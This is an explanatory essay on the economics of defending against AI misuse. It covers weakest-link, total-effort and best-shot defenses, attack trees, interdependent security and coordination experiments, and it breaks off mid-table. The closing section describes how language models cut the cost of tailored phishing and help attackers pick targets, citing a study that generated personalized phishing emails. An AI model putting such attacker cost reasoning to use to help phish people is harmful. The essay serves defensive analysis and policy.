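# When AI misuse defense is a weakest-link problem and when it is not

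## What are weakest-link, total-effort and best-shot defenses?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four categories: criminal content such as scams and blackmail, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. The defense against each is split among several groups. Volunteers and companies maintain the software that hackers probe, AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, sellers of synthetic DNA can check who is ordering what, online platforms take down fake accounts, and governments regulate only some of this.

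A government with more money to spend on defense against AI misuse has to decide who gets it. For cyberattacks alone, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several measures, including faster patching (the repair of software flaws), tools that favor defenders, and shared reporting of serious incidents. The government could fund the worst-defended organizations, spread the money across everyone, or give all of it to the team most likely to produce something all the others can use. The option that gives the most protection depends on how the separate efforts combine.

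Economists analyze these defenses using the idea of a public good, which *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines as a commodity that is available to all and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A repair to a program that millions of people run is close to a pure public good. Public goods are prone to free riding, which here means spending less on protection because others' spending also protects you. A company that makes its AI model safer bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so Blomquist and colleagues expect markets to supply too little safety. The size of the shortfall and who causes it depend on the structure of the defense, meaning the rule by which separate defenders' efforts combine into joint protection.

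### Three ways for efforts to combine

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian uses the walls of a city to explain three such rules. Two defenders make efforts x1 and x2, which combine into a joint effort F. The probability that the defense holds rises with F, but each additional unit of F raises it by less than the one before.

- **Total effort:** F = x1 + x2. There is one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of the work that all the builders put in.
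- **Weakest link:** F = min(x1, x2). The wall varies in height, and the enemy comes over at the lowest point.
- **Best shot:** F = max(x1, x2). The city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

Suppose one defender makes an effort of 2 and the other an effort of 8. Joint effort, F, is then 10 under total effort, 2 under weakest link and 8 under best shot. Under total effort, one more unit raises F to 11 whichever defender gets it. Under weakest link, it raises F from 2 to 3 if the weaker defender gets it and has no effect if the stronger one does. Under best shot, it raises F from 8 to 9 if the stronger defender gets it and has no effect if the weaker one does. The ministry's question therefore has three different answers, even before we consider what the defenders want or what their effort costs.

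The economist Jack Hirshleifer coined the terms "weakest link" and "best shot" in 1983, as Kovenock and Roberson (2010) note in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*. Until then, economists had mostly assumed that a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer imagined a round island whose inhabitants each build a stretch of dike along the shore. In Kovenock and Roberson's retelling, the person who builds the lowest dike determines how well the whole island is defended against a flood.

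Real defenses seldom sit exactly at one of these points, and Varian remarks that many systems mix them. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, fill in the ground between with a single formula, in which each effort is raised to a power ρ, weighted and summed, and the power is then undone:

F = (b1·x1^ρ + b2·x2^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is 1, F is a weighted sum of the efforts. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, F approaches the minimum effort, and as ρ grows without limit, F approaches the maximum. Goods near the minimum are called "weaker-link" goods, because low efforts count for more but don't entirely determine the result, and goods nearer the maximum are called "better-shot" goods. Suppose ρ is −1, the weights are one half each, and the efforts are again 2 and 8. Joint effort is then 3.2. One more unit from the weaker defender raises it to about 4.4,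 while one more unit from the stronger defender raises it to about 3.3. Helping the weaker defender is still much more effective, but unlike in a pure weakest-link problem, extra effort from the stronger defender also helps. Whether a problem is a weakest-link problem is therefore often a matter of degree.

Blomquist and colleagues briefly apply the three rules to AI safety. They classify shared safety standards as aggregate effort (their name for total effort), basic safety and monitoring capacity in every jurisdiction as weakest link, and breakthroughs such as methods for proving software correct as single best shot. This is a reasonable first classification, but it considers only the kind of work the defenders do. When an attacker is actively looking for a way in, which rule applies depends at least as much on what the attacker has to accomplish.

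### Routes and steps

A route is one complete way to carry out an attack, and a step is one thing that must succeed along that route. Security engineers draw routes and steps together as an "attack tree". Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) uses a safe as an example. A burglar can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination, but needs only one of these and will take the cheapest. But learning the combination by eavesdropping requires both that the owner say it aloud and that the burglar be listening, so the costs of the two steps add up.

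Across routes, the defense is a weakest link because it is only as good as its easiest route. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives the rules for combining steps along a single route, which depend on the quantity being measured. Costs add and probabilities of success multiply. The skill an attacker needs is the skill for the hardest step, since anyone who can manage that step can manage the others. Times add if the steps happen in sequence, but if they happen in parallel, only the slowest step counts.

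In this invented example, an attacker can try two routes into a company's payroll records. On the password route, the attacker tricks an employee into giving up a password (step one) and then gets past a second login check (step two). On the server route, the attacker breaks into an unpatched server and moves from there to the payroll database. Skill is measured on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Rule along a route | Password route | Server route | Easier route |
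|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | add | $2,000 + $3,000 = $5,000 | $1,000 + $7,000 = $8,000 | Password |
| Chance of success | multiply | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | Server |
| Skill needed | take the highest | max(2, 4) = 4 | max(3, 6) = 6 | Password |

The weakest point depends on the attacker. An attacker with little money or skill targets the password, while one who cares only about the chance of success targets the server.

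For an attacker who is short of money, adding $2,000 to the cost of either password step raises the cost of the cheapest attack from $5,000 to $7,000, so barriers along this route work by total effort. (Probabilities behave much the same way, because multiplying them amounts to adding their logarithms.) But once the password route costs more than $8,000, the attacker goes to the server instead, so work on passwords alone can raise the cost of the cheapest attack by at most $3,000. A similar limit applies to Schneier's safe, where the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of getting in rises only to $60,000, which is the cost of using threats instead.

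The skill an attacker needs, by contrast, depends only on the hardest step, which is the best-shot rule. If the company makes the password trick harder, from 2 to 4, an attacker still needs a skill of 4, because the login check already requires it. The same rule applies when an AI model helps an unskilled attacker. A model that writes perfect trick emails might lower the password trick from 2 to 1, but the route would still require a skill of 4. If a model instead coaches the attacker through the login check and lowers that step from 4 to 2, anyone with a skill of at least 2 can use the route. Uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using AI, therefore depends heavily on which step the AI helps with.

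The table depends on two assumptions. The first is that 0.4 is the chance of passing the login check *given* a stolen password, since multiplying the chances is correct only in that case. If whoever has the password can always get the login code too, perhaps because both are on the same laptop, the route succeeds half the time and the second barrier adds no protection. The second assumption is that the attacker tries only one route. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues treat the total chance of a successful attack as a separate quantity. For an attacker who tries both routes independently, that total is 0.20 + 0.24 − 0.048, or about 0.39. Halving the password route's chance of success cuts the total to about 0.32, even though the server, the likeliest single route, is no harder to attack. The weakest-link rule therefore applies less strictly to attackers who try several routes, because strengthening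 any route lowers their total chance of success.

### Who owns the links, and whose side the label takes

In the payroll example, one company controls all four steps and must divide a fixed budget among several weak points, against an opponent who will look for the gap. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) models this problem. A defender with budget X must hold all n weak points, an attacker with budget Y needs to take only one, and the side that spends more on a point wins it. When both play as well as they can, the defender covers every point equally, the attacker spends its whole budget on one point chosen at random, and the defense holds with probability 1 − nY/2X (if X is at least nY). A defender with ten times the attacker's budget holds 90 percent of the time with two weak points, but only half the time with ten. To keep the same odds, the defender's budget has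 to grow in proportion to the number of weak points.

Placing barriers one behind another reduces this problem considerably. Kovenock and Roberson study a defender whose attacker needs to win only one of several networks. In their measure of the defender's exposure, a target that is enough on its own for the attacker to succeed counts as 1, and a group of n targets that the attacker must win in full counts as 1/n. Four targets that are each enough on their own give an exposure of 4, while the same four arranged as two routes of two steps give an exposure of 1.

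There is no free riding here, because one owner pays for every defense and bears the loss. Suppose instead that an email provider filters out the trick messages, a software maintainer patches the server, and the company looks after only its login check and its database. Allocation is still a problem, but no one controls the whole budget. The email provider may spend less because it expects the login check to catch what its filter misses, and the company may see little point in improving the login check while the server is open to attack. How much each spends depends on the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no defender gains by changing only its own. A diagram of routes and steps isn't enough to find that equilibrium, because it doesn't show who pays for each defense.

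The labels also change with the point of view. Varian's formulas take the defenders' side, since F measures what keeps the system working. A defender's weakest-link problem is a best-shot problem for the attacker, who needs only one attempt to succeed. Kovenock and Roberson quote the Irish Republican Army's statement after it failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984: "We only have to be lucky once." Sometimes, however, the defender has the advantage. Paarporn and Marden give the example of a message that can get from sender to receiver over any one of several paths, so the attacker has to cut every path to stop it.

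The cost calculation also reverses for the defender. An attacker adds up the costs of the steps along each route and takes the cheapest route. A defender who wants to shut the attacker out completely has to find the cheapest step to block on each route and add up those costs across all routes. If the cheapest step to block costs $20,000 on the password route and $10,000 on the server route, closing both costs $30,000, and paying for only one leaves the other open.

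### Three questions to ask of any defense

Whether a group of separate defenders really forms a weakest link comes down to three facts about the attacker and the harm.

A weakest-link defense becomes more like a total-effort one when the attacker doesn't know which defender is weakest. Suppose a given attack would breach nine companies 10 percent of the time each and a tenth company 60 percent of the time. An attacker who knows which company is weakest succeeds with probability 0.6, while one who picks a company at random succeeds with probability 0.15, the average over the ten. Lowering the breach rate at one of the nine stronger companies from 10 percent to zero doesn't affect the informed attacker's chances, but it reduces the uninformed attacker's by one percentage point. Anything that makes it easier to search for the weakest defender, including AI tools, moves the defense back toward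 weakest-link.

**Can the attacker switch cheaply?** The $3,000 ceiling in the payroll example assumed that switching routes was free. If an attacker who has prepared for the password route must spend another $4,000 to retool for the server, the server costs $12,000 in all, and the company can usefully raise the price of the password route by $7,000 before the attacker switches. Switching costs matter in the same way when an attack could move from a protected target, supplier or platform to a less protected one, which is called displacement. These costs differ a great deal between an attacker who tries one method on thousands of targets and one who has singled out a victim.

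A defense is a weakest-link problem only if one successful attack harms everyone. On Hirshleifer's island, water that comes over the lowest dike floods every house. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) add a "weakest-target" game to the established ones because in many attacks, the attacker harms only the least protected defender. In that game, the defender with the least to gain from protection relative to its cost may even divert attacks from its neighbors. A DNA supplier that ships the makings of a contagious pathogen to the wrong customer endangers people who have no connection to the supplier. When a shop loses its takings to an AI-written scam, the harm falls mostly on the shop, so public funding to protect it needs a justification other than the weakest-link argument.

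## How much do separate defenders invest under each structure, and who free-rides?

Suppose a hospital and a small clinic share a system for patient records. Keeping it safe for a year is worth 10 to the hospital and 4 to the clinic, in any unit of money, and each unit of security effort costs either of them 1. How much effort each makes, and whether that protects the system, depends on how their efforts combine.

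Varian's model gives each defender the payoff

P(F)·v − c·x

Here v is what the defender gains if the defense holds, x is its own effort, c is the cost of one unit of effort, and P(F) is the probability that a joint effort of F is enough. Varian leaves the exact shape of P open, so a numerical example requires choosing a curve. A convenient one is P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), which gives a reliability of 0 with no effort, 0.63 with one unit, 0.86 with two and 0.95 with three.

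To find the equilibria, we need little more than the effort each defender would choose alone. Extra effort raises reliability at the rate e^(−F), which is worth 10e^(−F) per unit to the hospital and costs it 1. Alone, the hospital therefore adds effort until e^(−F) = 1/10, or F = ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The clinic has less at stake and stops at ln 4 ≈ 1.39. In general, a lone defender stops at ln(v/c), where reliability is 1 − c/v, or 0.90 for the hospital and 0.75 for the clinic.

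### Total effort: the keenest defender pays for everyone

Suppose reliability depends on the total hours that the two spend looking for flaws in the records software. The hospital wants a total of 2.30 from either source, so its best response is to top up whatever the clinic supplies. The clinic does the same, but only up to 1.39. If the clinic began by supplying 1.39, the hospital would add 0.92. The total would then exceed the clinic's target, so the clinic would cut back and the hospital would fill the gap, until the clinic did nothing. In the only equilibrium, the hospital supplies all 2.30 units. Its payoff is 10 × 0.90 − 2.30 = 6.70, and the clinic gets 3.60 while contributing nothing.

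The social optimum counts the benefit to both defenders, so effort should continue until 14e^(−F) = 1, which gives a total effort of ln 14 ≈ 2.64 and a reliability of 0.93. The loss from free riding is small here, since the two defenders together net 10.30 in equilibrium and 10.36 at the optimum.

The loss from free-riding is larger when the defender with higher costs does the work, a possibility Varian points out. Suppose the clinic has a good security engineer and can produce a unit of effort for 0.5. Its ratio of value to cost is now 8, still below the hospital's 10, so the clinic free-rides and the hospital does all the work at twice the cost per unit. At the optimum, the clinic would supply 3.33 units and the pair would net 11.83.

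The all-or-nothing split depends on every unit of effort costing the same. If each additional unit costs more, so that x units cost x²/2, the hospital contributes 1.40 units and the clinic 0.56, in proportion to what they have at stake. Free riding is then partial, which is probably closer to how organizations behave.

### Weakest link: nobody rides free, but nobody has to start

Now suppose the hospital and the clinic each guard their own entrance to a joint network, and an intruder who gets through either one reaches all the records. Neither defender gains by making more effort than the other. The hospital therefore does best by matching the clinic's effort up to a limit of 2.30, and the clinic does best by matching the hospital's up to 1.39.

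Any matched pair of efforts from zero to 1.39 is therefore an equilibrium. At 1.39 each, reliability is 0.75, the hospital nets 6.11 and the clinic nets 1.61. The hospital would like more protection but can't get it by working harder on its own entrance. At 0.5 each, reliability is only 0.39, and at zero the network is certain to fail, but in both cases neither defender gains by doing more alone. Both defenders prefer 1.39 to every lower level, so Varian treats it as the likely outcome.

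No one free-rides in the usual sense, because a defender who does less also loses protection. But even the best equilibrium has too little effort. Raising both efforts together costs 2 per unit and is worth 14e^(−x) to the pair, so the optimal effort is ln 7 ≈ 1.95 each, which gives a reliability of 0.86. The clinic has the least to gain from protection relative to its cost, and moving to the optimum would lower its net benefit from 1.61 to 1.48. The hospital's net benefit would rise from 6.11 to 6.63, so it could pay the clinic to go along and still be better off.

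Even at the optimum, reliability is lower under weakest link than under total effort (0.86 against 0.93). This is because every defender has to do the work under weakest link, not because incentives fail. Each unit of reliability therefore takes more work overall, and it makes sense to aim for less of it.

### Best shot: one defender provides, but which one?

In the last case, each defender can build a tool for detecting intruders, and both then use the better one. Varian calls this case equivalent to total effort, with the keenest defender making all the effort. Only one defender does contribute, and the hospital supplying 2.30 alone is an equilibrium, but it is not the only one.

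Suppose the clinic builds a tool with 1.39 units of effort. The hospital can use it without any effort of its own, for a benefit of 10 × 0.75 = 7.5. Under total effort, the hospital could add 0.92 units to the clinic's work and net 8.08. Under best shot, it can't add to the clinic's work and would have to build a better tool from scratch. Its best option for doing so takes 2.30 units and nets only 6.70, so it free-rides. The clinic has no other tool to rely on and does best by supplying exactly 1.39 units, so neither gains by changing its choice alone.

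This second equilibrium is worse for the pair, who net 9.11 instead of 10.30. It also exists only if the two defenders are fairly similar. If success were worth 3 to the clinic instead of 4, the hospital would get 6.67 from using the clinic's tool and 6.70 from building its own, so it would build its own. The cutoff is about 3.03. When the equilibrium does exist, the risk is that a defender with modest needs builds first and the others use its weaker tool instead of building a better one.

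| Structure and equilibrium | Hospital's effort | Clinic's effort | Reliability | Net benefit to the pair | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 2.30 | 0 | 0.90 | 10.30 | 2.64 in total; reliability 0.93; net 10.36 |
| Weakest link, best equilibrium | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 7.73 | 1.95 each; reliability 0.86; net 8.11 |
| Weakest link, worst equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | as above |
| Best shot, hospital provides | 2.30 | 0 | 0.90 | 10.30 | 2.64 from one defender; reliability 0.93; net 10.36 |
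| Best shot, clinic provides | 0 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 9.11 | as above |

### More defenders, and more varied ones

Under total effort, hospitals that each have a value of 10 and a cost of 1 supply 2.30 units of effort between them, however many there are, because beyond that level more effort would cost a hospital more than it gained. The optimal total rises with the number of hospitals, since each extra one also benefits. It is 4.61 for ten hospitals and 6.91 for a hundred. With ten, the defense fails 10 percent of the time instead of the optimal 1 percent, and each failure hurts all ten.

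Under weakest link, adding identical hospitals multiplies the benefits and costs of a higher common level of investment by the same number, so the optimum stays at 2.30 each. This is also the best equilibrium. The shortfall in the hospital-and-clinic example therefore comes entirely from the difference between the two defenders. In principle, a weakest-link group of any size can reach its optimum if its members are alike and each expects the others to invest at that level.

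With ten identical hospitals, best shot has ten equilibria of this kind, one for each hospital that might build the tool, and the model gives no way to predict which will occur. The builder nets 6.70 and each of the others nets 9, so each hospital would prefer that another build the tool.

Defenders are rarely identical, and when their costs differ, a larger group is on average more reliable under total effort but less reliable under weakest link. Varian considers defenders who value success equally but have different costs. The lowest cost in the group determines reliability under total effort, and the highest cost determines it under weakest link. A larger group is more likely to include both a very low-cost defender and a very high-cost one. Suppose each defender values success at 10 and has a unit cost picked at random between 1 and 5. With two defenders, average reliability is 0.77 under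 total effort and 0.63 under weakest link (taking the best equilibrium). With nine, the averages are 0.86 and 0.54.

Under weakest link, if everyone knows who the laggard is, improving any other defender is useless. If the hospital's stake rose from 10 to 100, both efforts would stay at 1.39, whereas halving the clinic's cost would raise them to 2.08. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) studies defenders who know their own costs but not each other's, and finds that an improvement in even one defender's likely costs benefits them all. Intuitively, any defender might turn out to be the laggard, so good news about one makes it safer for the rest to do more. The paper also finds that making defenders more similar can leave them worse off, so the result for identical defenders doesn't extend to every case in which differences shrink.

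### Who moves first

The results so far assume that the defenders choose at the same time how much to invest. If one invests first and the other can see how much, the results change, and under total effort they get worse.

Suppose the hospital sets its security budget in January and can't revise it, and the clinic sets its own in February. If the hospital budgets nothing, the clinic will supply 1.39 for its own benefit, and the hospital nets 7.5. If the hospital budgets 2.30, it nets 6.70. It therefore budgets nothing, and reliability falls from 0.90 to 0.75. This doesn't work when both choose at once, because the clinic knows that the hospital would rather add more than accept a reliability of 0.75. Committing early makes the hospital's refusal to add more believable. If the clinic goes first instead, it budgets nothing and the hospital supplies 2.30, as before. For total effort, Varian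 therefore advises letting the defender with the lower ratio of value to cost go first. The same order helps under best shot.

Under weakest link, moving in sequence helps because the first defender knows the other will match its investment up to a limit, so it can safely choose 1.39. This eliminates all the worse equilibria, whichever defender goes first. A visible first move therefore gives the other defenders a reason to invest under weakest link, whereas under total effort it lets the keenest defender free-ride.

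### When a few defenders can tip the rest

Many security decisions are closer to yes or no than to a choice of level. A company either requires a second login check or doesn't. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models such decisions, starting with an airline's choice of whether to screen baggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 came from Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport.

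In their numerical example, an airline without screening has a 20 percent chance of a loss from its own bags and a 10 percent chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. A loss costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. (The probabilities are far too high for aviation, but they keep the arithmetic readable.) Each airline's expected costs are then:

| | Other airline screens | Other airline doesn't screen |
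|---|---|---|
| Screen | 185 | 285 |
| Don't screen | 200 | 280 |

The 280 is 200 for the airline's own bags plus 80 for transferred ones. A transferred bomb matters only in the 80 percent of cases where the airline hasn't already lost the plane. Screening saves an airline 200 if the other airline screens but only 180 if the other doesn't, because some of the planes that screening would have saved are lost anyway. At a price of 185, each airline screens only if it expects the other to. Both screening and neither screening are therefore equilibria, and the cost to each airline is 185 if both screen and 280 if neither does.

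The price of screening determines what kind of problem the airlines face. Below 180, each airline is better off screening regardless of what the other does. Between 180 and 200, each will screen if it has credible assurance that the other will. Between 200 and 280, that assurance is no longer enough. Both airlines would be better off if both screened, but each does even better by not screening while the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When defenders fail to invest, the cause may therefore be the price of the defense rather than a lack of trust, and an industry meeting won't fix that.

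Kunreuther and Heal then turn to computer networks, where contagion is worse because a virus can copy itself to every machine. A bomb can explode only once, so adding airlines spreads the same danger over more planes. If k other computers are unprotected and each has a chance q of infecting yours, protection is worth only pL(1 − q)^k to you, where p is the chance of a direct infection and L is the loss. With the same numbers as before and ten participants, an airline still gains 181 from screening when the other nine don't screen, but a computer owner gains only about 77 from protection when the other nine are unprotected. As the number of unprotected computers grows, the owner's gain approaches zero.

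The same formula shows how a few defenders can tip the rest. Suppose protection costs 100 on this network of ten. If nobody else is protected, it isn't worth buying. If two owners protect themselves, each of the other eight faces seven other unprotected machines and would gain 96 from protection, which isn't enough. If three do, each of the remaining seven faces six other unprotected machines and would gain 106, so all seven buy protection. That makes protection worth its price for the first three as well.

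When defenders differ, the number who must be persuaded to protect themselves depends on which ones they are. Suppose there are nine ordinary computers, each with a 5 percent chance of infecting any other machine, and one server with a 20 percent chance. Protection costs 130 for a computer and 150 for the server, the other numbers stay the same, and nobody has protection at first. Persuading the server's owner is enough, because protection is then worth 133 to each ordinary owner, more than the 130 it costs. Without the server's owner, it takes four ordinary owners to tip the rest. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, call the smallest group that can tip everyone else the minimum critical coalition, and prove that it is also the cheapest group to persuade.

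This is a milder form of the weakest-link problem. One careless neighbor lowers the value of everyone's protection without destroying it, and the more reliably an infection spreads, the closer the network comes to the pure case. Kunreuther and Heal contrast computers with vaccination, where a person who can catch a disease only from other people has no reason to get vaccinated if everybody else already has. Other people's protection then replaces one's own, so some people free-ride even if all are identical. Predicting free riding therefore requires knowing whether a neighbor's protection makes one's own more or less valuable.

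### What people do in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (1987), Harrison and Hirshleifer tested these predictions by paying people to play games with all three structures. They expected the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. The results strongly confirmed this when participants moved one after the other, but when participants chose at the same time, they made only partial progress toward the theoretical ideal. Sequential play is an easier test for weakest link because a visible first move removes the bad equilibria.

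The economist David Levine sets out their best-shot game in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*. Two players could each pay in one of five amounts, and both received a benefit that depended on the larger payment:

| Larger payment | Benefit to each player | Net gain to a player who pays it |
|---|---|---|
| $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| $1.64 | $1.95 | $0.31 |
| $3.28 | $3.70 | $0.42 |
| $4.10 | $4.50 | $0.40 |
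| $6.50 | $6.60 | $0.10 |

A selfish player pays $3.28 if they expect the other to pay nothing, but pays nothing if they see the other pay any amount. The first mover should therefore pay nothing, leave the second to pay $3.28, and collect $3.70. Participants more or less followed this pattern. The pair would have earned the most, $6.70 together, if one player had paid $6.50. With a payment of $3.28 they earned $4.12, so the shortfall under best shot can be much larger than in the hospital example.

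Prasnikar and Roth repeated the game in 1992 with fixed roles over ten rounds. When players knew that their opponents faced the same payoffs, first movers paid nothing in the last eight rounds. When players knew only their own payoffs, most pairs still ended up with one person paying $3.28 and the other nothing, but in more than half of those pairs the first mover paid. As Levine observes, a first mover who always pays never finds out that the other player would have paid instead. This is good evidence that the best-shot problem has more than one stable outcome in practice, and that a defender can get stuck as the provider because it doesn't know what the others stand to lose.

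Weakest link is where theory and behavior part. The standard experiment comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Every player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 without seeing the others' choices. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, give the payoff as

0.6 + 0.2m − 0.1k

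where k is the player's own number and m is the lowest number in the group. If everyone picks 7, everyone gets 1.3. If everyone picks 1, everyone gets 0.7. A player who picks 7 when somebody else picks 1 gets only 0.1. Every matched number is an equilibrium, and all the players prefer 7. There is no laggard, because they all have the same payoffs. By Varian's reasoning this group should have no trouble.

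Pairs tend to reach the efficient outcome, and groups of three also do fairly well. In larger groups, according to Cartwright and colleagues' description of the literature, choices usually fall rapidly to the minimum. This failure comes from doubt about what the others will do, not from free riding, since nobody in these groups profits from someone else's effort. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, also attributes the pattern to this uncertainty and notes that the usual refinements of equilibrium theory don't explain it.

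Group size matters so much because each extra player is another who might pick a low number. Raising one's number by 1 costs 0.1 and brings in 0.2 if everyone else's number is at least that high, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above one half. Suppose each of the others will pick 7 with probability 0.9 and otherwise pick 1. In a pair, the chance that the other player picks 7 is 0.9. In a group of seven, the chance that all the others do is 0.53, just enough to justify picking 7. In a group of eight it is 0.48, so a sensible player picks 1. Once some players reason this way, the minimum drops, which gives the others a reason to pick lower numbers in the next round.

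Leadership helps, though less than the theory of sequential moves implies. Cartwright and colleagues had one member of each four-person group choose publicly before the others. In a significant number of groups, the leader chose a high level and the others followed, but in most groups efficiency stayed low. It made no difference whether the leader volunteered or was picked at random. The researchers attribute the low efficiency more to the leaders than to the followers. Their design only partially tests Varian's result, because the three followers still chose simultaneously and had to guess what the others would do. Other researchers have run three-person games in which everyone moves in turn and, in theory, the best equilibrium is the only one. Some coordination failure remained even in those games.

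All these players knew what a given effort would achieve, but defenders often don't. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) tested the effect of this uncertainty in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*. They put students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token paid in returned €0.05 to every member, and if the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15. In the weakest-link version, each member had to reach the threshold individually, while in the total-effort version only the group's sum counted. Some groups knew the threshold exactly (15 tokens each, or 150 in total), and others knew only a range (10 to 20 each, or 100 to 200 in total). Paying in 15 tokens cost a student €3.50, much less than the €15 loss it would help avoid if the others did their part.

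Everyone played once without communicating. They then played again in a new group, after each member had announced a nonbinding pledge and a proposal for the group. The average chance of reaching the threshold was as follows:

| Structure | Threshold | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Known | 30% | 90% |
| Weakest link | Uncertain | 2% | 15% |
| Total effort | Known | 30% | 60% |
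| Total effort | Uncertain | 37% | 50% |

In theory, when the threshold is widely uncertain, total effort has no symmetric equilibrium in which people contribute, because one person's tokens barely change the odds of success. Weakest link still has a range of such equilibria, because any one member can make the group fail. But in the experiment, cooperation collapsed under weakest link. Even when the threshold was uncertain only between 14 and 16 tokens, the success rate with pledges fell by half, to 46 percent.

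When the threshold became uncertain, average contributions hardly changed, but more players contributed very little. With a known threshold and pledges, 99 percent of the weakest-link players contributed at least 15 tokens. With the wide range of possible thresholds, 17 percent contributed fewer than 15 and 5 percent contributed nothing. If 5 percent of people contribute nothing, a random group of ten has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them, and 40 percent of the groups did have a member who contributed too little to meet any possible threshold. Under total effort, the other members could partly make up for such people. A survey of average security spending would have found almost nothing wrong with the weakest-link groups.

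The weakest-link result is large enough to trust even with only ten groups in each main condition. The total-effort result is less certain because Barrett and Dannenberg, whose design Carlsson and colleagues adapted, found that uncertainty cut success under total effort from 80 percent to 7 percent. The newer participants mostly kept their pledges and the earlier ones mostly didn't, which may explain why the results differ. But the earlier participants had also played five practice rounds and seen how others behaved, and the newer experiment can't establish the cause.

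Real defenders seldom know how much protection will stop an attacker, so the uncertain threshold matches their situation more closely. Varian's best weakest-link equilibrium is therefore a poor forecast for a large group whose members can't observe one another. In the hospital example, the best equilibrium has a reliability of 0.75 when each defender decides separately and the hospital doesn't pay the clinic to do more. A larger group of equally well-meaning defenders could end up far below that.

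## How does the attacker's choice of target change the structure?

Most people online neglect even basic security, yet only a small fraction of them seem to be harmed in any one year, which is hard to explain if the internet is a weakest-link system. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) attributes this to the attacker's costs. Someone who attacks people en masse has to make a profit on average, so they face the sum of everyone's defensive efforts. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may open an occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts would yield.

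### The mass attacker's accounts

Suppose an attacker tries one method on a million people. It works on 0.1 percent of them, and each success brings in $2,000, for a total of $2 million, or $2 per target. If each attempt costs $5, the attacker would lose $3 million, so nobody launches the attack, and the 1,000 people who would have fallen for it never learn that they were vulnerable. If each attempt costs $0.10, the attacker makes $1.9 million.

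At $1 per attempt, the attack pays as long as at least 500 of the million people are vulnerable. If 600 of the 1,000 vulnerable people fix their weakness, revenue falls to $800,000 against a cost of $1 million, and the attack stops. The other 400 are then safe without doing anything. This is free riding, as in Varian's total-effort case, except that here the protection arrives all at once, when the attack stops paying. It also doesn't matter which 600 people fix their weakness.

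Attackers used to give up a lot of reach by tailoring an attack. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) shows that $2,800 would pay for 350 million spam emails or for 386 tailored attacks that each took an hour. To compensate, the targeted attacker needs victims of much higher than average value, and needs to be able to identify them. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) calls an attack "scalable" if its cost grows more slowly than the number of people attacked. Ordinary phishing, which sends trick messages in bulk, is scalable. Herley listed spear phishing, which uses facts about the recipient, as not scalable.

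The argument applies only to attackers who want money. Someone who wants to shut down a hospital doesn't need to break even, so a low average success rate gives the hospital no protection.

### Finding the people worth attacking

An attacker who can't afford to try everyone can look for signs of weakness and attack only the people who show them. Herley works out how good those signs have to be. Let d be the share of people whom the attacker could profitably attack, C the cost of one attempt and G the gain from a success. When d is small, the attacker breaks even only if the sign is at least

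C / (G × d)

times as common among the profitable targets as among everyone else. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is a profitable target and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, so the sign has to be 500 times as common. For comparison, a mammogram is positive about 14.5 times as often in women who have breast cancer as in women who don't, and that test has decades of research behind it.

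AI can help the attacker meet this condition by lowering the cost of an attempt or by improving targeting. Suppose a tailored attempt costs $100 and a success brings in $2,000, so the attacker breaks even at Herley's figure of one success in 20. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $1, the sign needs to be only 5 times as common instead of 500. A hundredfold cut in cost helps the attacker as much as a hundredfold improvement in targeting, and is probably easier to achieve.

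Targeting has improved too. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes an early tool, built by Seymour and Tully, that picked out valuable social media users who were likely to fall for phishing, then wrote to them about topics from their own timelines. In one experiment, between 30 and 66 percent of recipients clicked.

### What a tailored attack costs now

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) provides the best measurement of cost. The study tested 7,741 university employees as part of the university's security training. Given only an employee's email address, the software searched the web, then used language models running on the researchers' own hardware to write a short profile of the person and a phishing email tailored to it. A senior researcher did the same by hand for 100 people, with five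 minutes per person for research and two for writing.

| Email | Share who clicked | Cost per email | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
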